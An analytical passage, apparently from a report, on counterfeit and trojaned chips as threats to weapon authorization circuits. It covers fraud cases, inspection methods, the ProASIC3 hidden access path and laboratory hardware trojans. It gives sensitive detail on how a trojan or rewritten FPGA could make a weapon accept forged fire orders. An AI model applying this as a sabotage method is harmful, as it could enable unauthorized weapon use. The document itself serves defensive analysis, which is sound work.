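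The agent told Yan that someone could steal the chips from a Navy base. Yan offered to supply fakes to leave in their place so that nobody would notice the theft. When the agent asked whether the fakes would work, Yan replied that they looked the same but were "not ok for function", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Chinese Nationals Arrested* (2015). In November his associate Daofu Zhang shipped eight fakes from China, each with a false Xilinx label. Agents arrested Yan, Zhang and Xianfeng Zuo on 10 December in Milford, Connecticut, where they had come to collect the genuine chips, according to the department's *Citizen of China Who Attempted Illegal Export of Advanced Military Computer Chips*.

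No swap took place, and according to the complaint, the agent, not Yan, suggested stealing from the Navy. The case shows that commercial parts traders were willing to help swap chips in government custody and could deliver fakes for the purpose within four months, but it does not prove that anyone has made such a swap.

Yan's plan matters more for authorization chips than the other cases do, because inspecting deliveries would not have caught it. VisionTech and Picone needed a buyer to accept a bad delivery, and a careful buyer could have refused it. Yan's plan would have replaced genuine chips already in the Navy's stock with fakes, leaving the stock records in order.

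FPGAs also suit this kind of theft better than ASICs. A blank FPGA is the same part for every customer, and the weapon maker loads the signature checker into it later, so the thief doesn't need to know anything about the weapon. A technician would have discovered Yan's fakes when trying to configure them. They would have left the Navy short of chips, but would not have made a weapon fire without an order. A saboteur would have to leave a working chip in place of the stolen one. If the Navy stored its FPGAs already configured, the saboteur could use a genuine Xilinx part with a different configuration, and inspecting the silicon would not reveal the change.

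### What a fake would do in an authorization chip

As far as the cases show, none of these defendants sold an authorization chip, so the effects of a fake one have to be inferred. They depend largely on how the chip controls the release line. In a fail-closed design, the line stays blocked unless the chip sends a signal to open it. In a fail-open design, the weapon can act unless the chip sends a signal to stop it. "Closed" here means blocked, as with a gate, whereas a closed electrical switch lets current through.

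| Defect in the fake | Fail-closed line | Fail-open line |
|---|---|---|
| Early failure: the chip goes dead | False refusal | False acceptance |
| Errors at extreme temperatures | Mostly false refusal | Mostly false refusal while the chip runs, false acceptance if it stops |
| Missing security feature | No effect until someone exploits it, then possibly false acceptance | The same |
| Older revision with a known flaw | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw |

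The most likely problem with a used chip sold as new is early failure, because part of its working life is already gone. It may pass every factory test and then fail two years later in storage.

Temperature errors come from re-marking. Manufacturers charge more for military-grade chips because they test them in extreme heat and cold and sometimes under strong vibration. A commercial chip with a military label has had no such testing. It may work on the bench but fail at altitude because some signals inside it arrive too late for the next step. In the hash unit or the arithmetic, this leads to a refusal, like any other random fault. But if the comparison result arrives late, the chip may read the previous check's result instead. If that was a yes, a forged order could pass straight after a genuine one. A designer can prevent this by resetting the result to no before every check.

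A missing security feature is harder to notice. Suppose the weapon maker specifies an FPGA that loads only configurations signed by the owner, but receives a cheaper model or a clone without that protection. The chip still verifies orders correctly, but it also accepts a new configuration from anyone who can reach it in a depot, who can then make it approve any order.

Much the same applies to an older revision of a chip. Manufacturers correct flaws in later revisions, and a false date code hides that a chip lacks the correction. The flaw may be harmless, or it may cause an occasional refusal. It is dangerous if it lets someone bypass the key store's protection, because the manufacturer may have published a description of the flaw when it fixed it.

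Fail-closed design does not protect against these last two defects, because the chip is still working and sends a valid signal when it wrongly permits an action.

### What fail-closed design can and cannot do

When a chip dies, the outcome depends on whether the system is designed to fail closed. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Naval Air Systems Command warned that failures in VisionTech's parts could ground aircraft or lead to mistaken attacks on friendly planes. Such an attack could happen if the default were wrong, for example if crews treated as hostile every plane that a failed identification computer did not recognise.

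A fail-closed line is still vulnerable if the permit signal is a steady voltage, because a short circuit in a worn chip can supply one. The designer can instead require a train of pulses that the chip generates only after a successful check. A broken or shorted wire stays at one level, so it cannot produce the pulses. A second circuit must then detect the pulses and open the line. That circuit could be counterfeit too, so it should be simple enough to test completely. It should also come from a different supplier, because two parts from the same bad batch may well fail around the same time.

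A deliberately altered chip could produce the pulses as easily as a good one, so the protection works only against accidents, which are what most counterfeits cause.

Blocking everything can also be unsafe. A weapon circling over an area may already have permission to attack when its commander sends a signed recall. If the chip has failed in the meantime, it cannot accept the recall, and a release line that holds its last setting will let the attack go ahead. For the weapon to fail closed here, its permission has to expire unless the commander renews it, but an enemy could then stop the weapon by jamming its radio.

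Counterfeits that cause only false refusals could also lead a military to weaken its protection against false acceptance. If an interceptor's chip refuses a valid order, the incoming missile gets through. A military that has lost interceptors to bad chips may ask for a manual override, which would allow firing without a valid signature.

### Inspection, from paperwork to power signatures

Checking documents is the cheapest way to screen parts, but it only catches sellers who cannot explain where a part came from and are unwilling to lie about it. Steve Kim, a Californian who sold counterfeit fans to the Defense Logistics Agency, answered questions about their origin with fake tracing documents, often signed under a false identity, according to Legal Newsline's *California man sentenced for selling counterfeit electronics to Defense Logistics Agency*. VisionTech's certificates were no more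 reliable. A buyer can get more from the paperwork by asking the manufacturer whether it made that lot and who bought it.

Inspectors next check the outside of the chip for sanded surfaces, uneven print, bent leads and impossible dates. This catches careless fakes, and customs officers stopped 35 of VisionTech's shipments because the parts were obviously counterfeit. It misses fakes with well-printed labels and genuine chips that have been stored badly for ten years. Most of the brokers and resellers in the Commerce Department's survey relied on visual inspection alone.

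With X-rays, an inspector can look inside a chip's package without opening it and see whether the silicon is the right size and whether the wires run to the right pins. An empty package or the wrong chip would stand out, but a used chip of the right type would look normal, as would an older revision with the same outline.

Opening the package lets the inspector read the maker's marks on the silicon itself and compare the circuit with a golden reference, a chip or design file known to be good. This is the best evidence of what a chip is, but it usually destroys the chip, so buyers open only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of a large delivery is fake and the inspector opens $n$ chips at random, the chance of missing every fake is

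$$(1-f)^n.$$

If 5 percent of the chips are fake and the inspector opens ten, the inspector finds no fakes about 60 percent of the time. The inspector must open 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Opening that many is tolerable for cheap memory chips but not for parts at Yan's price of $37,000 each. Sampling also gives little assurance against a single fake that someone has planted deliberately.

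Electrical tests leave the chip intact, so a buyer can run them on every part. Quick tests check that the chip works, while more careful ones measure leakage current and signal speed, which change with age. Thummala and colleagues note that genuine but aged parts can give the same readings as counterfeits, and that a buyer of commercial chips may struggle to get good reference values. Tests of an authorization chip should include forged orders, some sent immediately after genuine ones, at both ends of the temperature range. Engineers should also cut the chip's power in the middle of a check and watch the release line. These tests would find most of the accidental faults described above, but they would not reveal a missing security feature unless someone thought to try the attack it should block.

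A newer method compares power signatures. The current a chip draws varies with what it is doing, so a fixed task produces a recognisable trace. In 2026, Thummala and colleagues recorded 2,000 traces from an Atmel microcontroller while it encrypted data, and trained a neural network on 1,600 of them to recognise normal operation. They then loaded firmware with four malicious alterations. The network, set to flag 1 percent of normal traces, flagged 93.2 percent of the traces from the altered firmware.

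They also tried each alteration alone. The network flagged all traces from firmware with a trigger byte, 99.8 percent of those with an added delay, 52.6 percent of those with one flipped bit in the output, and none of those with a hidden command that the test never used.

Two of these results are odd. With random inputs, the one-in-256 trigger value would have come up in about four of the 1,000 traces, yet the network flagged every one. Either the researchers always sent the trigger value, or the network was reacting to some other difference between the two programs. The result for the hidden command is stranger, because Thummala and colleagues call it chance-level but report a score of 0 on a measure of separation where chance is 0.5. Unless that 0 just stands for a failed detection, the network rated every trace from the altered firmware as more normal than every trace from the original.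 Something other than the command must then have separated the two sets, perhaps a change in temperature between recordings, and the same thing could have improved the other results.

The experiment also included no counterfeit chips. All the traces came from one device in one session. Genuine chips from different production runs draw slightly different currents, so the buyer needs to know whether a fake differs from a genuine chip by more than that.

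If the headline figures did hold for whole chips, a buyer who screened 10,000 chips, ten of them bad, would flag about nine of the bad ones and 100 good ones. The buyer would have to examine all the flagged chips more closely, but that is still far less work than opening thousands. The buyer would also need a new set of reference traces for every chip model and probably for every firmware version.

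Thummala and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement at depots, during repairs and firmware updates. The best time to check an authorization chip would be just before installation. A check then would cover the months or years the chip had spent on a shelf, which is when Yan's fakes would have replaced the genuine chips.

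## Reports of deliberately altered hardware in the field

The sellers in the fraud cases wanted money, but other reports describe hardware that somebody altered to spy on its users, kill them or disable the equipment. These reports mix three different things: changes made in the foundry, changes made in shipment or by a front company, and undocumented features left by the maker. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017), a paper on building cryptographic hardware from untrusted chips, cites a maker's hidden access path, a 2014 report on networking equipment and a magazine article about kill switches as "documented real-world cases". The magazine had said that it could not confirm its main kill-switch story.

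The table ranks the best-known cases by the strength of the public evidence, strongest first.

| Case | Who altered the hardware, and where | Best public evidence | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | Israel, through front companies | Thousands of explosions, and an admission by Israel's prime minister | Details of the manufacture and sale |
| Network equipment, 2014 | The US National Security Agency (NSA), in shipment | An internal NSA document with photographs | How many devices, and whose |
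| ProASIC3 chip, 2012 | Actel, in its own design | Laboratory measurements, and the maker's account of a test facility | Whether customers could rely on its being disabled |
| Chips for the Soviet Union, 1980s | The CIA and American companies, at an unknown stage | A participant's account | What the chips did |
| Supermicro servers, 2018 and 2021 | Allegedly Chinese agents, at board factories | Unnamed sources | Whether it happened |
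| Syrian radar, 2007 | Allegedly a chip maker | Speculation | Whether it happened |
| Nvidia H20 chip, 2025 | Allegedly Nvidia | None | Whether the feature exists |

### The hidden access path in the ProASIC3

Actel, an American company, developed the ProASIC3 between 2002 and 2005, and Microsemi bought Actel in 2010. The chip is an FPGA that stores its configuration in internal flash memory, so it does not have to load the configuration from another chip each time it powers on. Actel told customers that nobody could read the configuration back "via JTAG or any other method". JTAG is the standard port for testing and programming chips.

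Microsemi has proposed the chip for the circuits that arm a fuze, a job very close to authorization. O'Neill (2016), in *High Reliability FPGAs in Fuze and Fuze Safety Applications*, urged weapon designers to consider the company's flash FPGAs, including the ProASIC3 family, for this purpose. He also listed the F-35 fighter among the users of its flash FPGAs. His slides cover reliability, radiation and power consumption, but not the access path that two researchers in Britain had reported four years earlier.

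*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) describes how the researchers found the backdoor. They first identified the chip's ordinary commands from programming files written by Actel's design software. They then tried the remaining command codes and measured the length of the data register each one selected. An unused code selects a one-bit register, but many undocumented codes selected longer ones, which meant that the chip had functions Actel had not described.

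Next they recorded the chip's power consumption while it ran the unknown commands. One command asked for a 128-bit key, and the chip concealed its check of that key about as well as it concealed its check of the customer's own passkey. With a standard oscilloscope, Skorobogatov and Woods estimated, an attacker would see a difference only after guessing 32 consecutive bits correctly. At 15 seconds a guess, that would take

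$$15 \times 2^{32}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

Skorobogatov and Woods had better equipment, patented by Quo Vadis Labs, the London company that employed Woods and sponsored the work. It compares successive power signals in dedicated hardware and measures a band 20 kHz wide instead of 200 MHz. Electronic noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth, so the narrower band alone reduces it about a hundredfold. In September 2012 they told a conference that they had extracted the key in 32 hours with components costing less than $100.

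The key unlocked factory test and debugging functions but did not by itself let the researchers read the customer's design. They report that, after working out the meaning of several control registers, they could read the configuration, change the keys and reprogram the chip. They also recovered a configuration from a chip that its owner had erased, so a weapon designed to wipe itself on capture may not protect its design.

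According to the researchers' statement, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), the same key opens every ProASIC3 and every chip in three related families. No update can remove this access path because it is part of the silicon. However, the researchers tested an industrial-grade chip because Actel's military-grade parts were not on public sale. Military parts have the same silicon and differ only in testing, so the result very probably applies to them too.

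### Backdoor or factory test feature

The story became public in May 2012 in a misleading form. Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* reproduces an earlier letter to government bodies, in which the researchers described an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Many readers concluded that a Chinese factory had sabotaged the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods replied that they blamed Actel. They had found traces of the feature in Actel's own design software, which a foundry would not have helped write.

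Microsemi replied that the researchers had found an internal feature used for factory testing and failure analysis. The company said it disabled this feature in every chip it shipped, and that once a customer had programmed a chip, only the customer's passcode could open it. Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reports that the company also said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings without technical details and access to the researchers' equipment. SecurityWeek asked what kind of device the researchers could have tested if the feature was disabled in shipped chips.

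Skorobogatov and Woods said instead that the passcode did not protect the hidden functions by default, because customers first had to set a special fuse that Microsemi did not tell them about. The two researchers could also extract the passcode itself.

Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), a sceptical blog post, suggests that both sides may have been right, because the chip has several levels of security and customers may have been shipping products at a lower level than they realised. Its author, Robert Graham, called the talk of China and the military dishonest but thought the central finding was real. Microsemi had assured customers that nobody could read the configuration back, but the researchers had done so, and Microsemi avoided the point in its reply.

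The two sides later came closer on the facts. In September 2012, Skorobogatov wrote in *Research project*, a dated log at the University of Cambridge, that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the path was the factory test interface. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether to call it a backdoor. Skorobogatov and Woods do, because it gives access to a customer's design where none is supposed to exist, and because Actel built it deliberately and protected it with a key. But a company that wanted to diagnose failed chips would also build such a path deliberately and protect it. The evidence shows that Actel intended to create the access and keep quiet about it, but it is far from showing that Actel intended to harm customers.

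### Why the name matters little to a weapon

Suppose a weapon maker had loaded a signature checker into a ProASIC3. Reading the configuration would tell an attacker little of use, but an attacker who could also rewrite it could add a bypass that made the weapon accept a forged order. The result would be the same whether Actel had built the access path for spies or for its own test engineers.

The attacker would need to reach the JTAG port, which normally means handling the weapon in a store or depot, but Skorobogatov found that many systems connect the port to a network so the owner can update the chip remotely. Graham argued that the military buys such chips for their heat tolerance and mostly does not care about their encryption. That may be true of many parts, but buyers need to care who can rewrite a chip that controls whether a weapon fires.

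Closing the hidden path would not have secured the ProASIC3 either. The chip can accept encrypted updates, and Skorobogatov and Woods extracted the key for these in a hundredth of a second. They then bypassed the check meant to reject altered configurations. A customer could set a permanent lock against all further programming, but Skorobogatov and Woods report defeating the lock in minutes by disturbing the chip's operation.

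Two common defences against trojans would also have failed to stop the path. Comparing a suspect chip with a golden reference would show no difference, because every genuine ProASIC3 contains the path. Using an honest foundry would not have kept it out, because it was part of the design.

A leftover test feature can make a foundry attack easier. A commentator quoted on Schneier on Security thinks it highly improbable that a factory could add a function this complex to someone else's chip. But if the designer has already included the function and switched it off with a single bit, the factory only has to switch it back on.

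The maker's motive matters to a buyer choosing the next chip, because the buyer can persuade an honest maker to document its test functions and explain how to disable them.

### Equipment altered in shipment or by a front company

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. In the document, an NSA manager describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, installed hidden devices, repacked the boxes and sent them on. Photographs show people opening a Cisco carton. Cisco denied helping, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The document is good evidence because the agency wrote it for its own staff. It concerns network equipment, not weapons, but it shows that an attacker who knows where hardware is being delivered can alter it in transit, without access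 to a chip factory.

On 17 September 2024, thousands of altered pagers that Hezbollah had distributed to its members exploded in Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said BAC Consulting in Budapest had made them under licence. Hungary's government said BAC had no factory there, and the New York Times reported that BAC was an Israeli front. In November 2024, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

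Reuters reported that the explosive was inside the battery packs, and that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. The pagers worked normally until the attack. The case proves that a state can control a supplier, sell altered equipment to a chosen enemy and keep the secret for months. A front company selling authorization chips would also know its customer, unlike Thomson's scrap dealer. But the payload was explosive, so the case is not evidence of tampering with silicon.

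### Claims without an altered device to examine

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had arranged for factories to add tiny spy chips to server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro later said that outside investigators had found no malicious hardware. In February 2021 Bloomberg published a longer version that added claims about altered servers at the Pentagon, and Supermicro rejected that version too.

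Bloomberg has not retracted the reports, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The lack of a board weakens this claim more than it would most, because so many companies supposedly had boards to examine. Even if true, the reports would be evidence of a part added during assembly, not of a trojan in a foundry's silicon.

The evidence of sabotage is weaker in the Syrian case. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and Syrian radar gave no warning. Adee (2008) traces the sabotage theory in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* to bloggers, who guessed that commercial processors in the radar contained a backdoor that someone had activated by sending a code. An unnamed American contractor also told her that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into processors used in French military equipment. Her magazine, IEEE Spectrum, could not confirm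 the contractor's claim.

The earlier, rival explanation is that Israel blinded the radars with sophisticated jamming, which *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons* (New York Times, 2009) attributes to early accounts. AFP's *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (2011) still described the kill switch as speculation, and Bentham's Gaze's *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (2018) still described it as a rumour. An expert named Lindahl told AFP that Israel would gain from spreading the story even if no kill switch existed. The kill-switch mechanism is at least plausible, since a radar, like an authorization chip, has to process signals that an enemy sends it.

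On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for sale in China under US export limits. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips but published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. In December 2025 the company described optional software that can show data-centre operators where their chips are, and again denied that it could shut the chips down remotely. Reuters had reported in August that US officials were hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. If that report is correct, the trackers were added during shipment and don't support the claim about the H20 itself.

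### Whether anyone has confirmed a foundry trojan in a weapon

No government, manufacturer or independent laboratory has publicly confirmed a foundry-inserted trojan in a weapon in service. The closest thing to confirmation is an account by Weiss, a former White House official, in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article in a CIA journal. He writes that in January 1982 he proposed feeding doctored technology to Soviet spies who were stealing Western technology. The CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American industry. Weiss writes that altered computer chips "found their way into Soviet military equipment".

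Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004) adds that the chips were designed to pass acceptance tests and fail sporadically later.

Weiss was in a position to know, but he names no chip or weapon and does not say whether the companies altered the chips in design, in the foundry or afterwards. He writes that the Soviets never detected the programme, while Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary quoted in The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy*, says they came to understand that they had been stealing bogus technology. Both men presented the programme as an American success, and the CIA approved Reed's account for publication.

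The lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence of safety only if somebody would probably have found a trojan and announced it. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one such trojan exists, and $d$ the probability that the public would have heard of it. If nobody has reported one, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 20 percent, a $d$ of 90 percent would lower the figure to about 2 percent, while a $d$ of 10 percent would lower it only to about 18 percent.

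The true value of $d$ is probably low. A dormant trojan causes no fault that would prompt an investigation, and a sporadic failure looks like wear. Skorobogatov and Woods needed two weeks and special equipment to scan one type of chip, even though any copy they bought would have contained the access path they found. A trojan confined to one military production run would be much harder for outsiders to find. A government that found one might keep quiet to hide the weakness or study the attacker.

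Reports that a trojan exists deserve the same caution. Weiss thought his plan would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. A state can get some of that benefit from a rumour alone. Companies that sell detection equipment also gain from alarm, and Skorobogatov and Woods's letter about the "Chinese" chip ended with a request for funding.

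There is still some reason to think foundry trojans are rare. The NSA and Israel achieved their aims by intercepting or selling finished equipment, which let them choose the victim. A foundry trojan would go into every chip made with the altered masks, including chips for customers the attacker had no interest in, and any of those customers might find it.

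## Hardware trojans built in the laboratory

University researchers have built hardware trojans and had several manufactured, though nobody has publicly confirmed a foundry trojan in a weapon. Most of the demonstrations below attacked processors or encryption circuits, and none attacked a signature checker. A trojan that ruins an encryption circuit can be almost useless in an authorization chip.

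### A processor that accepts the wrong password

In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues altered the Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.8 million logic gates, for their paper *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*. They edited the processor's design text, loaded the result into an FPGA and ran Linux on it. In practice, a rogue employee of the design's owner could make such a change, as could the supplier of a bought-in processor.

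One alteration added 959 gates to a processor, an increase of 0.05 percent. When a particular sequence of bytes passed through it, the processor stopped keeping programs out of each other's memory. A program with no special rights could then take over the machine. The attacker can make the sequence long enough that nobody would trigger it by chance.

Another alteration added 1,341 gates and let the processor run a small program hidden from the operating system. The attacker delivered this program in an unsolicited network packet. Linux had to read the packet before discarding it, and reading it was enough to activate the trojan. The program then detected any login attempt with the password "letmein" and changed the result of the password check to true. It removed itself after the login.

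The owner would have been unlikely to notice the attack from the machine's speed. An attacker who logged in this way and copied a file slowed other programs by 1.34 percent on average, compared with 1.32 percent for one who had the real password. If the attacker left the hidden program running, the slowdown rose to 13 percent.

The demonstration by King and colleagues comes closest to a false acceptance. It turned a failed password check into a pass without altering the software that made the check, and a signature check has the same yes-or-no result. The trigger is a cheat code, which an attacker could send to an authorization chip in a forged order. If a weapon runs its signature check as software on a processor, the attack would need little change, although the attacker would have to know that software well enough to find the check. If a dedicated circuit checks the signature, the attacker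 would have to force the circuit's result wire, which would probably take fewer gates.

### Four trojans in a finished layout

A foundry receives only the layout, not readable design text. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues doubted that a foundry could easily add gates to a finished layout, because finding space for them and connecting them can be impractical.

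Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, showed that inserting a trojan can be quick. They laid out four encryption cores as an honest designer would, then played a single dishonest foundry employee with access to the layout, the foundry's cell library and ordinary design software. They added a trojan to each core in a little over an hour and had the chip manufactured in a 65-nanometre process. They used a standard feature of the software, meant for small late corrections, that fits new cells into the gaps between existing ones. One of the cores already filled 73 percent of its area, according to TalTech, their university in Tallinn, but they still found room for a trojan.

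Each trojan leaks the core's secret key through the chip's power consumption. When the core finishes an operation and would normally be idle, the trojan draws one of four different amounts of power, and each amount stands for two bits of the key. The differences are only a few microwatts, but an oscilloscope can detect them. The trojans worked in every chip that Perez and Pagliarini tested.

The hour excludes preparation. TalTech reports that the researchers refined the method over many months and that the whole project took more than a year. But a dishonest employee could also prepare in advance, so an hour is a reasonable estimate of the time needed with the victim's layout.

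In an authorization chip, the leak would help an attacker little unless the weapon held a shared key or an identity key, and the attacker would still need to get close enough to measure the chip's power. The method of insertion does carry over. To time the leak, Perez and Pagliarini had to connect their trojan to the wire that signals the end of an operation, and a checker's accept signal is a similar control wire. But their target was easier, because common encryption cores have a regular structure that an expert can recognise in a layout. Their trojan also did not need the extra gates required to recognise a cheat code. The experiment therefore does not show that a trojan for forced acceptance would fit as easily.

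A team led by Georg Sigl at the Technical University of Munich also put four trojans into its own chip to test how well different methods detect them. *Post-Quantum Chip Has Built-in Hardware Trojan*, a summary on the CPS-VO research portal, describes the chip as an accelerator for Kyber, a method for agreeing on secret keys. Kyber uses mathematics similar to that of ML-DSA, so the Munich chip should be a better stand-in for a modern signature checker than the TalTech cores, although it makes no authorization decision.

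### A trigger the size of one gate

A trojan that counts rare events with ordinary digital logic needs hundreds of gates. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, replaced the counter with an analogue circuit about as big as a single gate. It contains a capacitor, which gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches and slowly leaks charge the rest of the time. If each switch raises the voltage by $\Delta V$ and leakage lowers it at a rate $L$, the voltage builds up only when the wire switches more often than

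$$f_{\min} = \frac{L}{\Delta V}.$$

Above a certain voltage, the trojan forces one stored bit to a value the attacker chose. When the switching stops, the charge drains away and the trigger resets.

Yang and colleagues put A2 into the OR1200, another open-source processor, and had it manufactured, also at 65 nanometres. They connected the trigger to a wire that signals division by zero. Normal programs hardly ever divide by zero, but an attacker can write one that does it continually. Once triggered, A2 forced the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system, which gave the attacker's program full control of the processor. The attack worked on the manufactured chips, and a varied set of standard test programs did not set it off.

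Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has only the finished layout and must work out which wires to use. During one test program, about 3 percent of the processor's wires hardly ever switched, which gives the attacker many quiet wires to choose from. Finding one that the attacker can also control takes some reverse engineering, which Yang and colleagues say is easier when the chip has a public specification.

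A2's payload would suit a signature checker very well, because it forces a single bit and the checker's decision is a single bit. The trigger would be harder to adapt, because an attacker can only send messages to a signature checker, whereas on the OR1200 the attacker could run any ordinary program. In simulation, A2's basic trigger reset 0.8 microseconds after the wire stopped switching, and a slower version reset after 25 microseconds. So a wire that switched once per order, or about every 0.7 milliseconds in El-Hadedy and Hwu's checker, would never charge the capacitor. The attacker would need a wire that switches rapidly during a single check, and only for messages that nobody would send by accident. Not every checker will have such a wire, and a designer could search for one before sending the chip to the foundry.

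Yang and colleagues mention a radar whose processor triggers the trojan when it detects a certain type of aircraft. They expected this to be possible but did not test it. They also warn that small differences between chips can make the trojan impossible to trigger in some and easy to trigger by accident in others. In a large stock of weapons, one accidental release could start an investigation that exposes the trojan in all of them.

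### Trojans hidden inside standard cells

Dorschel and colleagues' attack swaps one genuine standard cell for another. Two papers from 2026 examine cells that someone has altered internally.

Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *LIB-TRAP*, assume that the foundry supplies its customer with a tampered cell library. The library contains a buffer, a cell that simply strengthens a signal, with a few extra transistors that do nothing. The customer designs the chip with this library and takes its size and power consumption as normal. During fabrication, the foundry replaces one of these buffers with an active version. If $A$ is the normal input and $P$ is a hidden one, the output changes from

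$$Y = A \quad\text{to}\quad Y = A \text{ or } P.$$

Whenever $P$ is on, the output is stuck at 1.

In a signature checker that signals acceptance with a 1, a single altered buffer on the result wire would be enough to cause a false acceptance. Dharavath and colleagues simulated altered buffers in an encryption core, a network controller and a memory controller, but did not demonstrate a practical trigger. They connected the hidden input to randomly selected wires nearby, and an ordinary wire would probably switch during factory tests and make the chip misbehave. A usable trojan would need a rare signal as its trigger, and the extra gates to detect that signal might be easier to find than the buffer.

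The paper reports that machine-learning programs had trouble distinguishing infected designs from clean ones using totals such as area and power. Its results show the memory controller's switching power rising almost tenfold with the tampered 130-nanometre library, which would reveal the trojan if correct. But the paper puts the overhead for this design at 4.6 percent, so the larger figure is probably due to a misplaced decimal point.

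Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, put the trigger inside the cell too. Their altered cells work normally until a chosen sequence of rare events occurs inside them, and then give a wrong output. They altered 10 or 20 cells in each of four circuits, using design software and no manufactured chips. The extra area ranged from 3.63 percent in a circuit of 1,990 gates to 0.03 percent in one of about 160,000.

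None of the detection methods tested found the trojans. Most could not have, because they examine the list of gates and the connections between them, which was identical for the clean and infected designs. Seeing a difference would have required looking inside the cells or measuring a finished chip. Random simulation with up to 100,000 test inputs did not find the trojans either.

To make a signature checker accept an invalid signature, an attacker would have to alter a cell that carries the decision. A library supplier who tampers with cells before the customer has designed the chip cannot know which cell that will be. Saravanan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can see the finished list of gates. A foundry could extract that list from the layout, but an outside library supplier might never receive it.

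### A trojan with no added parts

Becker and colleagues designed a trojan that adds no gates, transistors or wires. Chip makers treat small areas of silicon with other elements, called dopants, and the type of dopant determines how a transistor conducts. By changing the dopant in a few places, a foundry can make a gate give the same output whatever its input, without changing any wiring. Some companies already use a similar technique to stop competitors from copying their chips, so it is evidently practical to manufacture.

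The main target was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces each 128-bit number by encrypting a changing value $c$ with a changing key $K$:

$$r = \mathrm{AES}_K(c).$$

The trojan fixes all of $K$, and all but $n$ bits of $c$, at values that only the attacker knows. This raises the attacker's chance of guessing a number from $2^{-128}$ to $2^{-n}$. With $n = 32$, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. The numbers still look random to anyone without the fixed values, because AES scrambles its input thoroughly. The output passed the statistical tests that NIST publishes for random number generators. Each time the generator starts, it runs a self-test that compares a 32-bit checksum with a stored one. The attacker can search for fixed values that give the right checksum.

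In another design, Becker and colleagues used altered dopants to leak a key through power consumption. They tested their trojans in simulation, not in manufactured chips. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that the altered dopants are easier to see than Becker and colleagues believed. An inspector can detect them by photographing the layer of contacts just above the silicon, which takes at most 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer.

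The weakened generator would not affect an authorization chip that only checks signatures, because checking a signature requires no random numbers. But if a chip with this trojan generated the signing key in the commander's equipment, an attacker who knew the fixed values could search for the key and then sign orders. Every weapon would accept those orders, even with its authorization chip working correctly.

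Altered dopants could also disable part of the check permanently. Yang and colleagues argue that such trojans are easier to find by testing, because it is hard to build an elaborate trigger using only the existing circuits. A signature checker may be an exception, because a trojan that disables the size limit on the response $z$ needs no trigger. The chip would still accept genuine orders and reject modified ones, but an attacker could forge signatures.

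A buyer can test for this by sending an oversized response, as El-Hadedy and Hwu did. The response must satisfy every other condition, because an arbitrary one would fail the hash comparison whether or not the size limit worked. Tests of the chip's internal signals could also reveal a wire that never changes. Intel left the usual test circuits out of its random number generator so that nobody could use them to attack it, which made the trojan of Becker and colleagues easier to hide. The designer of an authorization chip must also weigh the help test circuits give in finding trojans against the risk that attackers will use them.

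### Making a layout harder to alter

An added trojan needs empty space on the chip, free paths for its wires and enough spare time in the circuit that the extra delay causes no errors. Layout hardening means designing the chip to leave as little of each as possible.

Packing the cells tightly is not enough to keep a trojan out. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) notes that designers normally fill 60 to 80 percent of the area and cannot fill all of it, because the wires would no longer fit. According to *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), A2 needs only about 20 of the small slots into which designers place cells, and some will always be free. Filling the gaps with dummy cells does not help much, because a foundry can remove them. A foundry can also move working cells to make room for the trojan, which Wang and colleagues call a second-order attack.

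*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and Pagliarini, 2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in all, hardened layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process. Three experts then tried to insert trojans into them. The designers had to meet industrial standards, with no timing errors or violations of the manufacturing rules, and neither side could use dummy or spare cells. Even the most highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

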